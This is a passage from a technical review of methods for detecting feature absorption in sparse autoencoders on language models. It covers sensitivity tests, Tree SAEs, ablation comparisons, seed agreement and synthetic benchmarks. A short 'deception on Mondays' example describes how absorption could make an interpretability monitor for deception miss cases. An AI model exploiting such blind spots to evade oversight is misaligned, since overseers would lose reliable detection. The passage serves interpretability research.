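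This test is not designed to find absorption and would rarely find it. An absorbed instance does not activate the main latent, so it can enter the test only through the random passages, and few of those will contain one. The description "words that start with S" could therefore get a nearly perfect score for a latent that fires on every such word except *short*.

To look for absorption, a researcher could instead have the language model judge every token in a large sample and collect those that fit the description but don't activate the latent. The judge would have to be very accurate. Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, the latent misses 5% of these instances because of absorption, and the judge wrongly applies the description to 1 in 1,000 of the other tokens. In a million tokens, the candidates would include 50 absorbed instances and about 1,000 mistakes by the judge, so only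 about 5% of them would be real cases of absorption.

The description itself may also be wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that a test based on descriptions may be unable to distinguish an inaccurate description from a latent that fails to fire where it should. Their own test does without descriptions. For each latent, it works as follows:

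1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the latent from a sample of two million tokens.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and its SAE, and record the share that activate the latent. This share is the latent's sensitivity.

When they added automatic descriptions to the prompt in preliminary experiments, the new texts became less likely to activate the latent, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general.

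They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents they tested, 1,347 looked easy to interpret, scoring at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, a measure of how well a description predicts a latent's firing. About 6% of these (82) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the texts written to match them, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

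Human judges confirmed that the text generator did not cause most of these misses. Without knowing where each text came from, they rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

This is good evidence that interpretable latents can have unexplained gaps, but it does not show how many come from absorption. Tian and colleagues treat absorption as a special case of low sensitivity. They also found that average sensitivity drops as SAEs get wider, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs absorb more. But ordinary feature splitting could also contribute to this drop, if the generator writes texts that are slightly too broad for a narrow latent.

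The test may also miss a lot of absorption. The language model receives only passages that activate the latent, so "short" would never be among the examples for latent 6510. If absorption affects 5% of the texts the generator might write for a latent, all ten texts would avoid the affected cases 60% of the time, and the latent would appear to have no gaps. Writing a few hundred texts per latent would largely fix this if the generator varied its wording enough.

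The requirement for 15 activating passages excludes rare latents, meaning any that fire much less often than 1 token in 130,000. This requirement and a check that shortened passages still activate the latent together removed 79% of the latents in Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs. The exclusions are less of a problem for finding absorption, because main latents are usually more common than the latents that absorb from them.

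To connect a miss to absorption, a researcher would need to check which other latents fired on the missed text and how much each added along the silent latent's decoder direction. If the same latent supplied most of the missing amount on many texts, absorption would be a plausible explanation. If none did, the SAE might have lost the information, or the model might not have represented it.

These methods replace the human labels used to train a probe with labels from a language model. This helps because a language model can process thousands of latents without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. But what each latent is expected to respond to still depends on the model's description. If the model described latent 6510 very precisely, as "starts with S, except *short*", the latent's failure to fire on *short* would no longer count as a miss. The methods therefore work best when the language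 model generalises as a person would and leaves out the exceptions.

Like spelling labels, the judge's labels apply to the text, not to the model's activations. Training a probe on them would address this and turn the SAEBench metric into an automatic test for every latent that a language model can describe. The test would still be supervised, and its results would depend on the judge's concepts.

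### What Tree SAE adds to co-firing

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE builds hierarchies into the SAE. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and gives each latent at most one parent, from an earlier layer. A latent with a parent can fire only if its parent fires too. The training loss also pushes the earlier layers to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. During training, the method periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that need more children.

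Complete absorption between an assigned parent and child is impossible because the child's latent cannot fire without the parent's. The parent's latent could fire very faintly while the child's latent supplies its direction, but the loss discourages this because the parent's own layer would then reconstruct the activation badly. A latent under a different parent could still absorb the feature. On first-letter absorption, Tree SAEs trained on GPT-2 small do clearly better than Top-k SAEs and about as well as Matryoshka SAEs.

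For a detector, the more useful part is the criterion that Cao and colleagues add to coverage. Coverage alone accepts false pairs such as "time" and "Republican". It also makes very common latents look like parents of almost everything. One latent with no clear meaning fired on about 20% of tokens and had perfect coverage of many specific latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require a high reconstruction score:

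score = the smaller of q · D(child) and q · D(parent)

Here D(child) and D(parent) are the latents' decoder directions, and q is the direction of a linear probe trained to separate the tokens on which the child's latent fires from all other tokens. The probe needs no human labels because its labels come from whether the child's latent fires. A high score means both decoder directions point partly towards whatever distinguishes those tokens.

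Both criteria can be computed for an already trained SAE, as Cao and colleagues did for Top-k and Matryoshka SAEs. They sampled 100 possible parents from the more active half of each SAE's latents and used co-firing to find possible children. A pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five that best matched the child's probe. Training one probe per latent is also feasible, since an SAE with 16,384 latents would need 16,384 probes, compared with 134 million for one probe per pair of latents.

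To find complete absorption, the detector would have to reverse the coverage criterion and look for pairs with a high reconstruction score whose latents almost never fire together. Requiring a high score would remove pairs such as "short" and "table", which exclude each other but should have little in common.

How the probe is trained determines whether the score stays high for a real parent and child. In the four-feature experiment, the child's latent fires on inputs with f₁ + f₂, and the other relevant inputs have f₁ alone or neither feature. A probe that separates these two groups by the widest margin points along f₂ alone, because f₁ occurs in both groups. Its score for the pair is therefore zero, with or without absorption. A probe that takes the difference between the groups' average activations keeps part of f₁ and scores about 0.62, again with or without absorption. The difference-based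 probe would therefore suit this purpose better, although it would also pick up more features that only tend to occur with the child.

The child's encoder direction is a poor substitute for the probe. Cao and colleagues show that it ends up almost perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction, as in the two-feature proof, so it cannot distinguish true parents from false ones.

Two child latents with the same parent could also pass the reversed test. If the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have both absorbed a "weekday" feature, their decoder directions share that component and the latents never fire together. The detector would then need to find a third, more general latent that fires on the other weekdays.

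Cao and colleagues found a related problem with latent 7487, which responds to "Monday". The "time" latent ranked third among all latents for similarity to its probe. Latent 4002, which responds to tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes, ranked second. They conclude that relying on the reconstruction score alone could identify the wrong parent, and they use coverage to prevent this. A detector for complete absorption cannot use coverage this way, because the true parent's latent would not fire with the child's either.

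## Comparing downstream effects and separately trained autoencoders

To find complete absorption, a detector needs evidence that two latents carry the same information even though they never fire on the same token. Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, looked for this evidence in the model's later layers. If absorption has mixed a feature into two latents, removing either one should have similar effects downstream. This method needs no labels or probe, but it did not work in practice.

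### Shared effects in the simplest case

Their model of a parent and child is close to the two-feature proof. Let f₁ be the direction of "starts with S" and f₂ the direction of "short", perpendicular and always of strength 1. An SAE with complete absorption then has two latents:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Bias | Decoder direction | Fires on f₁ at | Fires on f₁ + f₂ at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
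| Main | f₁ − f₂ | 0 | f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbing | f₁ + f₂ | −1 | f₁ + f₂ | 0 | 1 |

Chanin and colleagues' version of the absorbing latent has the encoder direction f₂ and no bias (the encoder's constant offset), which works equally well when the child never occurs alone. Either way, the reconstruction is perfect and the two latents never fire together.

A second SAE can be used to measure the effects of ablating a latent. Suppose this SAE has no absorption, so one of its latents reads f₁ and another reads f₂. Ablating the main latent on "Sam" removes f₁, which changes only the second SAE's f₁ latent. Ablating the absorbing latent on "short" removes f₁ + f₂, which changes both of the second SAE's latents. The overlap suggests that the two ablated latents share a feature. Unlike the weights of a single pair, these effects also show which ablated latent is the main one, because its effects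 are a subset of the other's.

Ehrenborg and colleagues want the second SAE to be close to the first, so that the model does little computation between them. They suggest that the best choice might be an SAE trained on the same layer from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights.

The method also has to pool each latent's effects over many inputs before comparing them. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity that compares effects one input at a time, and prove that it is limited, to a first approximation, by how much the two latents fire together. The similarity is zero for latents that never fire together, however alike their effects are.

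### Deception on Mondays

Absorption may also affect features that overlap without either implying the other. Ehrenborg and colleagues' example is "deception" and "Monday". With g as the direction for deception and h as the direction for Monday, an SAE could learn three latents:

| Latent fires on | Encoder direction | Bias | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| deception, except on Monday | g − h | 0 | g |
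| Monday, except with deception | h − g | 0 | h |
| deception on Monday | g + h | −1 | g + h |

The bias keeps the last latent inactive when only one feature is present. Reconstruction is again perfect, and no two of these latents fire together. An input with both features needs one active latent instead of two, but the SAE uses three latents to represent two features. Anyone monitoring the first latent to detect deception would miss every case that also involves Mondays.

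To find this pattern, Ehrenborg and colleagues assume that the second SAE has one latent that responds mainly to deception, one that responds mainly to Monday and one that responds to both. Ablating either "except" latent changes the latent that responds to both, and also one latent that the other ablation doesn't change. Ablating the combined latent changes all three. If the second SAE had only the deception and Monday latents, the "except" latents would have no effects in common, but the effects of each would still be a subset of the combined latent's. Ehrenborg and colleagues tested only the simpler case of a parent and child.

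### The experiment on Gemma 2 2B

They used two Gemma Scope SAEs. The first reads the output of the MLP in layer 20, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The second reads the residual stream at layer 21. The text came from the Pile, a large public collection. The procedure was:

1. For each prompt, set one latent of the first SAE to zero throughout, and record how much every latent of the second SAE changes at the final token.
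2. Add up these changes over all the prompts. This gives each latent of the first SAE an effect vector, with one entry per latent of the second SAE.
3. Discard every pair of latents that ever fired on the same token, using co-occurrence data from about a million prompts.
4. Rank the remaining pairs by the cosine between their effect vectors.

As a check, they looked at the strongest links between individual latents in the two SAEs. Most of these links joined latents with plausibly related meanings, so the ablations seem to have measured real relationships between them.

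The ranking did not separate absorbed pairs from the rest. A histogram of the cosines lacked the two peaks that such a separation should have produced. When they tested pairs on a few prompts, they found some that looked like absorption at both ends of the ranking, and some high-ranking pairs were clearly wrong. They report no success rate and judged subjectively what looked like absorption, but a cosine that worked well would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

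The setup may have made success unlikely. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found no evidence of absorption in the MLP SAEs they trained, though they caution that the metric may not suit such SAEs, so it is unclear how much absorption there was to find. Measuring only at the final token also loses information, because a latent that fires earlier in the prompt can affect that token only through the attention step between the two SAEs. Ehrenborg and colleagues suggest averaging over all tokens, or measuring at the token where the latent fires or the one after it.

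### False alarms and possible remedies

Some high-ranking pairs were unrelated. Ehrenborg and colleagues hope that more data would remove these, since the effects may have been similar by coincidence. Coincidence seems most plausible for rare latents, whose effect vectors depend on only a few prompts.

Other pairs fired together once the team wrote a suitable prompt. More text might not help, since a million prompts had not included one, and the sample sizes calculated earlier for rare latents also suggest this. The team proposes having a language model write the prompts. Given one latent for "starts with E" and another for "related to pachyderms", the model should produce "elephant". If both latents fire on that word, the pair can be discarded. If only one does, that is much better evidence of absorption than never firing together in random text, because both descriptions apply to the word.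 The method could therefore confirm candidates as well as remove them, as long as the descriptions are accurate.

The remaining false alarms were pairs of latents that each respond to a single token, such as "Barack" and "Obama". These can never fire together, but they have similar effects on the model's next-token predictions. Ehrenborg and colleagues suggest using toy models to look for a property that separates absorption from feature splitting, which might also help here. A simpler filter would discard pairs in which both latents respond to only one token. It would retain the pair made up of the "short" latent and the main S latent, because the latter responds to many words.

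They also note that the ablations are slow and that a gradient-based approximation might replace them. The approximation would make it easier to collect more data but would not change what the cosine measures.

### Why the cosine may hide absorption

Even with unlimited data, the cosine between effect vectors could be low for a real case of absorption. Suppose the second SAE has clean latents for the parent and child, and the child is s times as strong as the parent. Up to scale, the main latent's effect vector is (1, 0) and the absorbing latent's is (1, s). The cosine between them is

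1 / √(1 + s²)

The cosine between the effect vectors is 0.71 if the two features are equally strong. But latent 1085's cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction implies that s is about 8, which would lower the cosine between the effect vectors to about 0.12 as well. A pair like "Barack" and "Obama" could easily score higher. This calculation is not in the post, but it offers one explanation for the missing second peak.

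A measure based on subsets would avoid the problem, because in this example the absorbing latent has every effect that the main latent has, whatever the value of s. Ehrenborg and colleagues suggest the Jaccard index as an alternative to the cosine, but it would still be low for an absorbing latent with many effects of its own, because it divides the number of shared effects by the number of effects that either latent has.

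The results of ablation also depend on the choice of text. Suvorikova and colleagues' analysis implies that, if the later layers act linearly, the pooled comparison amounts to a cosine between the two decoder directions after those layers have transformed them. Ablation then improves on comparing weights only if the layers amplify the shared direction. They clearly do on spelling prompts, where about 1.4% of the squared length of latent 1085's decoder direction accounted for nearly all of the latent's influence on spelling. In ordinary text, a word's first letter seldom matters to the model's predictions, and ablating the "short" latent will mostly show the effects of losing the word's meaning. Prompts that call for the parent feature would make the comparison more sensitive, but writing them requires some idea of what the parent is.

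### When both SAEs have absorbed the same feature

The method also fails if the second SAE has absorbed the same parent into the same child. Ehrenborg and colleagues show this by following the two ablations through:

- Ablating the first SAE's absorbing latent on "short" changes the input to the second SAE from f₁ + f₂ to 0. The second SAE's absorbing latent drops from 1 to 0, but its main latent was already silent and stays silent.
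- Ablating the first SAE's main latent on "Sam" changes the input from f₁ to 0. The second SAE's main latent drops from 1 to 0, and its absorbing latent stays silent.

The two ablations no longer affect any of the same latents. The team points out that if the method could work in this case, it would not need a second SAE, because the first could serve as its own reference.

Partial absorption in the second SAE weakens the signal without removing it. Extending the calculation above, with d as the second SAE's degree of absorption, gives:

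| Absorption in the second SAE (d) | Cosine, equal strengths | Cosine, child 8 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Measuring effects on the model's output, or on its raw activations in a later layer, would avoid this blind spot because neither contains latents that could absorb anything. But a raw change is not divided into parent and child parts, so the subset test could no longer be used.

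### How far SAEs from different seeds agree

How much absorption is missed by comparing two SAEs depends on how often both absorb the same features. Studies of seed variation provide only indirect evidence of how often this happens.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of Top-k SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if its encoder and decoder cosines were both at least 0.7. By this standard, SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more latents in common across seeds.

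*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 Top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on GPT-2. The study required a decoder cosine of only 0.7 for a match, and on average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. These unstable latents tend to be rare and to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Latents for single words can be stable, so a "short" latent may well recur from seed to seed.

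A latent that recurs across SAEs may not absorb the same feature in each, and these matching rules cannot show whether it does. For example, if we use the two-feature proof to compare an SAE without absorption to one with complete absorption, the parent's latents have a decoder cosine of 1 and an encoder cosine of 0.71, while the child's latents have a decoder cosine of 0.71 and an encoder cosine of 1. Both pairs just pass the 0.7 threshold. If the child is eight times as strong as the parent, all four cosines are at least 0.99. Two SAEs could therefore appear to share both latents even though only one of them has absorption.

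Comparing latents by their effects instead of their directions can still miss absorption. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ablated matched latents in SAEs trained on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A pair passed if its error, the squared difference between the two effects divided by the squared size of the first, was at most 0.25. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, while none did when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions. This is good evidence that many latents have similar effects across seeds. But suppose the second SAE's main latent matches the first latent except that absorption silences it on inputs that account for a fraction φ of the first latent's squared activation. The error measured at the SAE's own layer is then exactly φ, so a latent that had lost a fifth of its activity, as in the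 four-feature experiment, would probably still pass.

Separately trained SAEs may well share a lot of absorption, because the training loss rewards absorption whatever the seed and the SAEs learn from data with the same hierarchies. Differences between two SAEs also do not imply that either is free of absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with otherwise similar ones trained on 500 million. Under Paulo and Belrose's matching rule, the paired SAEs shared 29% of their latents for a batch Top-k design and 47% for a ReLU design. The SAEs trained on less data often had better absorption scores.

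Using several reference SAEs would help if absorption varied independently from run to run. If each of five references had a 75% chance of absorbing the same pair, all five would absorb it only 24% of the time. But if absorption follows the pattern Gerasimov and colleagues found for latents, some pairs will be absorbed in nearly every run, and more seeds will not expose them. Their method of building an SAE from the most stable latents could then preserve absorption instead of removing it.

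None of these studies compared which tokens the SAEs had absorbed. For first letters, one could easily run the existing metric on SAEs from several seeds and measure how much their lists of absorbed tokens overlap. The Gemma Scope SAEs would be a poor choice for this test because they all started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team. Ehrenborg and colleagues' two SAEs therefore shared a seed, although they took different activations as input, and it is unclear how much the shared seed mattered.

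### A narrower SAE as the reference

Chanin and colleagues found that wider SAEs tend to show more absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw the same trend across three widths for both ReLU and Top-k SAEs, and also found more absorption in sparser SAEs. A narrow SAE might therefore have an intact "starts with S" latent when the corresponding latent in a wide SAE fails to fire on some words that start with S.

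This suggests a direct comparison without ablation. For each latent in the narrow SAE, a detector would find the latent in the wide SAE with the most similar decoder direction, collect the tokens on which only the narrow SAE's latent fires, and check which other latents in the wide SAE contribute along that direction on those tokens. This is the SAEBench projection score with the narrow SAE's latent in place of the probe. Ordinary splitting is more likely if a second latent in the wide SAE with nearly the same decoder direction covers the missing tokens, while absorption is more likely if a few more specific latents each contribute a little of the direction.

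Suvorikova and colleagues' transport method could make the comparison depend less on choosing a single best match, because it divides a latent's activity among several counterparts. In their two-latent model, this division corresponds cleanly to the absorbed share, but that need not hold in a full SAE, where all the latents compete for counterparts. Their experiments on real SAEs measured disagreement between seeds and did not test for absorption.

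Peng and colleagues' results for an initial "a" show what such a comparison might find. The general latent had far larger gaps in their 2,048-latent SAE than in the 512-latent one, but the gaps had nearly closed in the largest SAE, which could use more active latents per input (a higher L0). A higher L0 may therefore matter more for the reference SAE than having fewer latents. This would need checking for each model, because Dalili and Mahdavi found more absorption at higher L0 on GPT-2.

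A narrow SAE is also more prone to feature hedging, and a hedged latent can fire on a correlated feature when the feature it appears to track is absent. Suppose the narrow SAE's latent for the HTML attribute "rel" also fires on style sheets. If a style sheet lacks that attribute, the wide SAE's "rel" latent correctly does not fire, and the comparison would show a gap. Hedging does less harm in a strict hierarchy, where the extra firing occurs on inputs that should activate the latent anyway.

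The narrow SAE must also have a latent for the parent. With only a few thousand latents, it is likely to have one for initial letters or common topics, but probably not for one particular kind of deception.

### Meta-SAEs as the reference

A meta-SAE breaks an SAE's decoder directions into components, which can serve as a different kind of reference. In the "Einstein" example, the components included a possible parent feature, "starts with E", that nobody had to name in advance. A detector could group the latents whose decoder directions contain a given component, find the most general latent in the group, and check whether it stays inactive when the others fire. This would narrow the search from millions of pairs to a manageable number of groups, although "Barack" and "Obama" might well end up in the same group.

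The existing evidence consists of examples like this one and doesn't measure how many absorbed features a meta-SAE recovers. A meta-SAE may miss the parent feature if its component is small. If the parent accounts for 1.4% of the squared length of an absorbing latent's decoder direction, leaving it out raises the meta-SAE's squared error by only that amount. A sparse meta-SAE will usually reduce its error more by using its few active components to represent the word's meaning. The "Einstein" example shows that a spelling component can be large enough for a meta-SAE to recover, but latent 1085 may be more typical.

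A meta-SAE also has little data to train on, since an SAE with 16,384 latents provides only 16,384 decoder directions. In Ghosh and colleagues' batch Top-k experiments, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its latents with the one trained on 500 million. The comparison is rough because a meta-SAE is smaller and can reuse its data, but its components may still depend heavily on the seed. A component that appeared in several independently trained meta-SAEs would be a more credible parent.

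### Matryoshka SAEs as the reference

Matryoshka SAEs are the reference best supported by measurements for Gemma 2 2B, because they had low first-letter absorption in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, though they reconstruct activations slightly less well. A Matryoshka SAE could replace the second SAE in Ehrenborg and colleagues' method, since it would be less likely to have absorbed the same pair. It could also replace the narrow SAE in a direct comparison of firing patterns. Its smallest subset of latents tends to hold the most general ones, so the positions of two latents give some indication of which is the parent.

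However, the protection against absorption is uneven. In Ghosh and colleagues' configuration, an SAE with 16,384 latents must reconstruct each activation using its first 512 latents, then its first 1,536, 3,584 and 7,680, and finally all of them. A parent among the first 512 latents has to fire on "short" if the "short" latent comes later, or the smaller subsets will reconstruct that word badly. But if the parent and child are both in the last group, which holds more than half the latents, every subset contains either both or neither, so the design does not discourage absorption. A Matryoshka reference should therefore be most useful for broad concepts and least useful for narrow ones with narrower children.

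Matryoshka SAEs introduce feature hedging. They had low first-letter absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but not in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments. A researcher would need to test a Matryoshka SAE on labelled concepts before relying on it for unlabelled ones.

Combining references helps only if their errors tend to differ. A narrow SAE and a Matryoshka SAE could agree because both have hedging. A wide SAE with a higher L0 should have less hedging than either, so a gap that shows up in comparisons with both the wide SAE and a Matryoshka SAE would be a stronger candidate for absorption.

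## Validating a detector when the true features are unknown

Agreement between several reference SAEs can strengthen the evidence that a candidate pair is absorbed, but estimating by how much requires measuring the detector's errors. The two most important rates are recall, the share of truly absorbed pairs that the detector flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Calculating either requires a list of the truly absorbed pairs. No such list exists for a language model, so researchers have to rely on artificial data with planted features, concepts with known labels, published word hierarchies, and human or model judgement of the flagged pairs.

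### Planted features

Researchers who generate artificial data know every feature and when it is present, so they can count a detector's errors exactly. The four-feature experiment is a small example, and *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* extends the idea to features that only sometimes occur together. A detector that fails on such data is not worth pursuing. But success is weak evidence that it will work on a real SAE, where it must search far more than the six pairs that four latents make.

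Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test. Their standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The model generates an activation as follows:

1. Choose which features fire. The most common fires on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, with weak correlations between them.
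2. Switch off every child whose parent is absent. If several siblings would fire, keep one at random.
3. Give each remaining feature a strength, which averages between 4 and 5, and scale each child's strength by how strong its parent is.
4. Add up the features' directions, weighted by strength, along with a constant offset.

About 34 features are active on an average input. The feature directions start out random and are then pushed apart, but each still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that Gemma 2 2B would have this much overlap if it represented a billion features.

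*SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents because real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU. The paper compares five designs trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. The table uses figures from Decode Research's documentation for the benchmark. F1 here measures how closely a latent's firing matches the presence of its best-matching feature. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks its active latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones did not.

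| Design | F1 at L0 of 20 | F1 at L0 of 25 | Variance explained at L0 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 78% |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Batch Top-k | 0.82 | 0.73 | 79% |
| Standard L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 77% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 84% |

Logistic regression probes reach a mean F1 of 0.97 on the same activations, and no SAE design comes close. The features here are linear directions, so a wrong theory of how models represent concepts cannot explain the SAEs' errors.

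None of the benchmark's metrics measures absorption, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall absorption causes. Absorption of a parent feature lowers a latent's recall, but so does too tight a limit on active latents. Hedging adds false positives. Decode Research attributes the better scores of some designs at an L0 of 20 to absorption. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active on an average input, and an SAE that uses one latent for a parent and child together needs fewer than 25 active latents. This explanation is plausible, but the published scores do not test it.

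With this data, a researcher could count cases of absorption directly. For each parent feature, they could take the latent with the closest decoder direction as the main latent and collect the inputs where the parent is present but that latent is inactive. An input counts as a case of absorption if the decoder direction of an active child's latent has a substantial component along the parent's true direction. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.036, so for any given parent and child, a component of 0.15 would rarely arise by chance.

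The standard model is still too easy in two respects. First, parents and children have similar strengths, so a latent that has fully absorbed one parent should have a decoder cosine of about 0.7 with it, compared with 0.12 between latent 1085 and the probe direction. A weight-based detector could therefore have high recall on SynthSAEBench but miss most absorption in Gemma 2 2B. Second, related features in the standard model do not share directions, whereas many of the likely false alarms in a real SAE come from related concepts that do, so the measured false-positive rate would be too low.

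In another respect, the data may be unfairly hard. Each child feature's strength follows its parent's and otherwise varies by only a little over 10%. This is fairly close to the case in which activations cannot determine the features, so there are some cases of partial absorption that no detector could settle.

A designer can change most of this, since the software allows other strengths, hierarchies and correlations. Two useful additions would be children eight times as strong as their parents, and families like world B in the two-worlds example, where "oblong" and "square" share a direction but neither implies the other. A detector that flags the world B families is finding overlap rather than absorption. Even with these additions, the test covers only the structures its designer thought to include. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same point about their benchmark, and add that nobody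 knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate.

### Controls with known answers

Metrics that researchers have used for years can fail on planted features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check several of the SAEBench metrics. He left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses a specific fault and does not measure general quality. He trained 35 SAEs and added an oracle, an artificial SAE with exactly the true decoder directions and activations. Spurious correlation removal measures how well ablating latents removes a bias from a classifier. At its standard setting, this metric ranked the oracle below 11 of the trained SAEs.

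The same design would suit an absorption detector. The oracle contains no absorption, so every pair the detector flags in it is a false alarm. A researcher could then plant absorption in the oracle by silencing a parent's latent whenever a chosen child is present and adding the parent's direction to that child's decoder. Planting it fully in some pairs and partially in others would show how severe absorption must be before the detector finds it. Because the oracle looks up its activations instead of computing them with an encoder, it cannot be used to test a detector that reads encoder weights.

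Chanin also included SAEs with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The shuffled SAE is especially useful because its latents fire exactly as before but add the wrong directions. If a detector flags the same pairs of latents in the shuffled and original SAEs, it isn't using the decoder, so it cannot be measuring whether one latent carries another's direction.

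Anyone reporting results on planted features should also state how many parent and child features the SAE learned. In synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining around 71% of the variance. Absorption in the strict sense requires one latent for the parent and another for the child, so SAEs like these would contain few real cases, and a low number of flags would not show that the detector is accurate.

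Artificial activations have no later layers to pass through, so a method that measures effects on a model's output cannot run on them, though one that compares effects on a second SAE can. Chanin similarly had to leave out two SAEBench metrics because one requires real text and the other requires a real model to intervene on. Part of the validation therefore has to use a language model.

### Hiding the labels

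The most direct test on a language model uses first-letter absorption. A researcher would run the detector on a Gemma Scope SAE without spelling labels, then compare its flags with the supervised metric's results. The ablation metric is convenient here because it identifies an absorbing latent for each absorbed token, which gives a list of pairs such as latents 6510 and 1085.

A validation should not penalize the detector for any letters that no latent tracks well. It could use the rule from Cao and colleagues, who count a letter as represented only if a latent detects it with an F1 above 0.4. It should also hold out some letters while the detector is being designed. Latent 6510 is the standard example in this field, so designers will probably check their detectors on the letter S, and success there would then prove little.

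The test scores a flagged pair only if it includes a letter's main latent. If each letter has one main latent, an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 426,000 such pairs, or 0.3% of all pairs.

Errors in the supervised ablation metric also distort a detector's measured precision. Suppose an SAE contains 200 absorbed pairs for first letters, but the metric lists only 100 of them because it leaves out partial and shared absorption. A perfect detector would flag all 200 and appear to have a precision of 50%, while a worse detector that flagged only the listed pairs would score 100%. A researcher would therefore need to examine disagreements between the detector and the metric before counting them as detector errors.

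### When the supervised metrics disagree

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák (2026) applied the two supervised metrics to a concept outside spelling, whether a word begins with a capital letter, and got different results. This is one author's unreviewed report, though he has published his code and results.

Dvořák began by repeating the first-letter test on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The average absorption rate was 3.2%, and it fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445, much as earlier studies of this model had found. Last letters gave a similar curve. He then tested capitalisation with a stricter form of the projection metric than SAEBench's published score, counting a token only if a single latent other than the main ones dominates by a ratio of three.

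| Test for capitalisation | Tokens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Projection metric | 130 | 0.12 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19) |
| Projection metric with random directions | 130 | 0.03 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08) |
| Ablation metric, Gemma 2 2B | 727 | 0 |
| Ablation metric, Gemma 2 9B | 273 | 0 |

As a control, random directions replace the capitalisation direction, so any absorption the metric still detects must come from chance overlap. The projection metric flagged about 16 of the 130 tokens, while random directions would give about four. The capitalisation result is therefore probably not pure chance, but it is weak compared with spelling, where the same metric gave a rate of 0.53.

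The zeros from the ablation metric would mean little if the model could not recognise capital letters or if the metric did not work at that layer. Dvořák checked both. Gemma 2 9B recognised capitalised words with 91% accuracy, and the metric detected absorption on 4.5% of tokens in the spelling task at the same layer and L0. He also lowered spelling accuracy to about 90% by changing the number of examples in the prompt and corrupting some of them. The metric still detected absorption of about 1.7% to 3.5%.

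These controls support the claim that the metrics disagree about capitalisation, but they do not show which metric is right. Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports relative to the ablation metric, and suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents because capitalisation is common and correlates with many other features. If so, ablating any single latent would not have a large effect. But the ablation metric is designed to exclude absorption shared between latents, so its zeros could also mean that absorption is real but spread over several latents.

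Dvořák acknowledges that the experiment is narrow. Capitalisation was the only non-spelling property with enough tokens, since words in full capitals and common suffixes gave samples of only 9 to 33. All the SAEs came from one family of models and one training recipe. He also has no example of a practical mistake caused by relying on the projection metric.

When Dvořák varied how well Gemma performed the first-letter task, the ablation metric's absorption rate rose from 1.1% at 53% accuracy to 3.0% at 97%, while the projection metric stayed near 0.60. Changing the prompt could therefore change a detector's agreement with the ablation metric, even with the same SAE and flags. It makes sense to score a detector against both metrics and report the tokens on which they disagree separately.

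Broader sets of labels, such as Dalili and Mahdavi's ten concept families, would make the test less dependent on spelling. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) proposes building a supervised dictionary of all the concepts relevant to a particular task and comparing an SAE with it. Such a dictionary would provide several possible parents at once and show whether the model uses them. However, it covers only tasks that researchers understand well enough to label, where an unsupervised detector is least needed.

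### Word hierarchies

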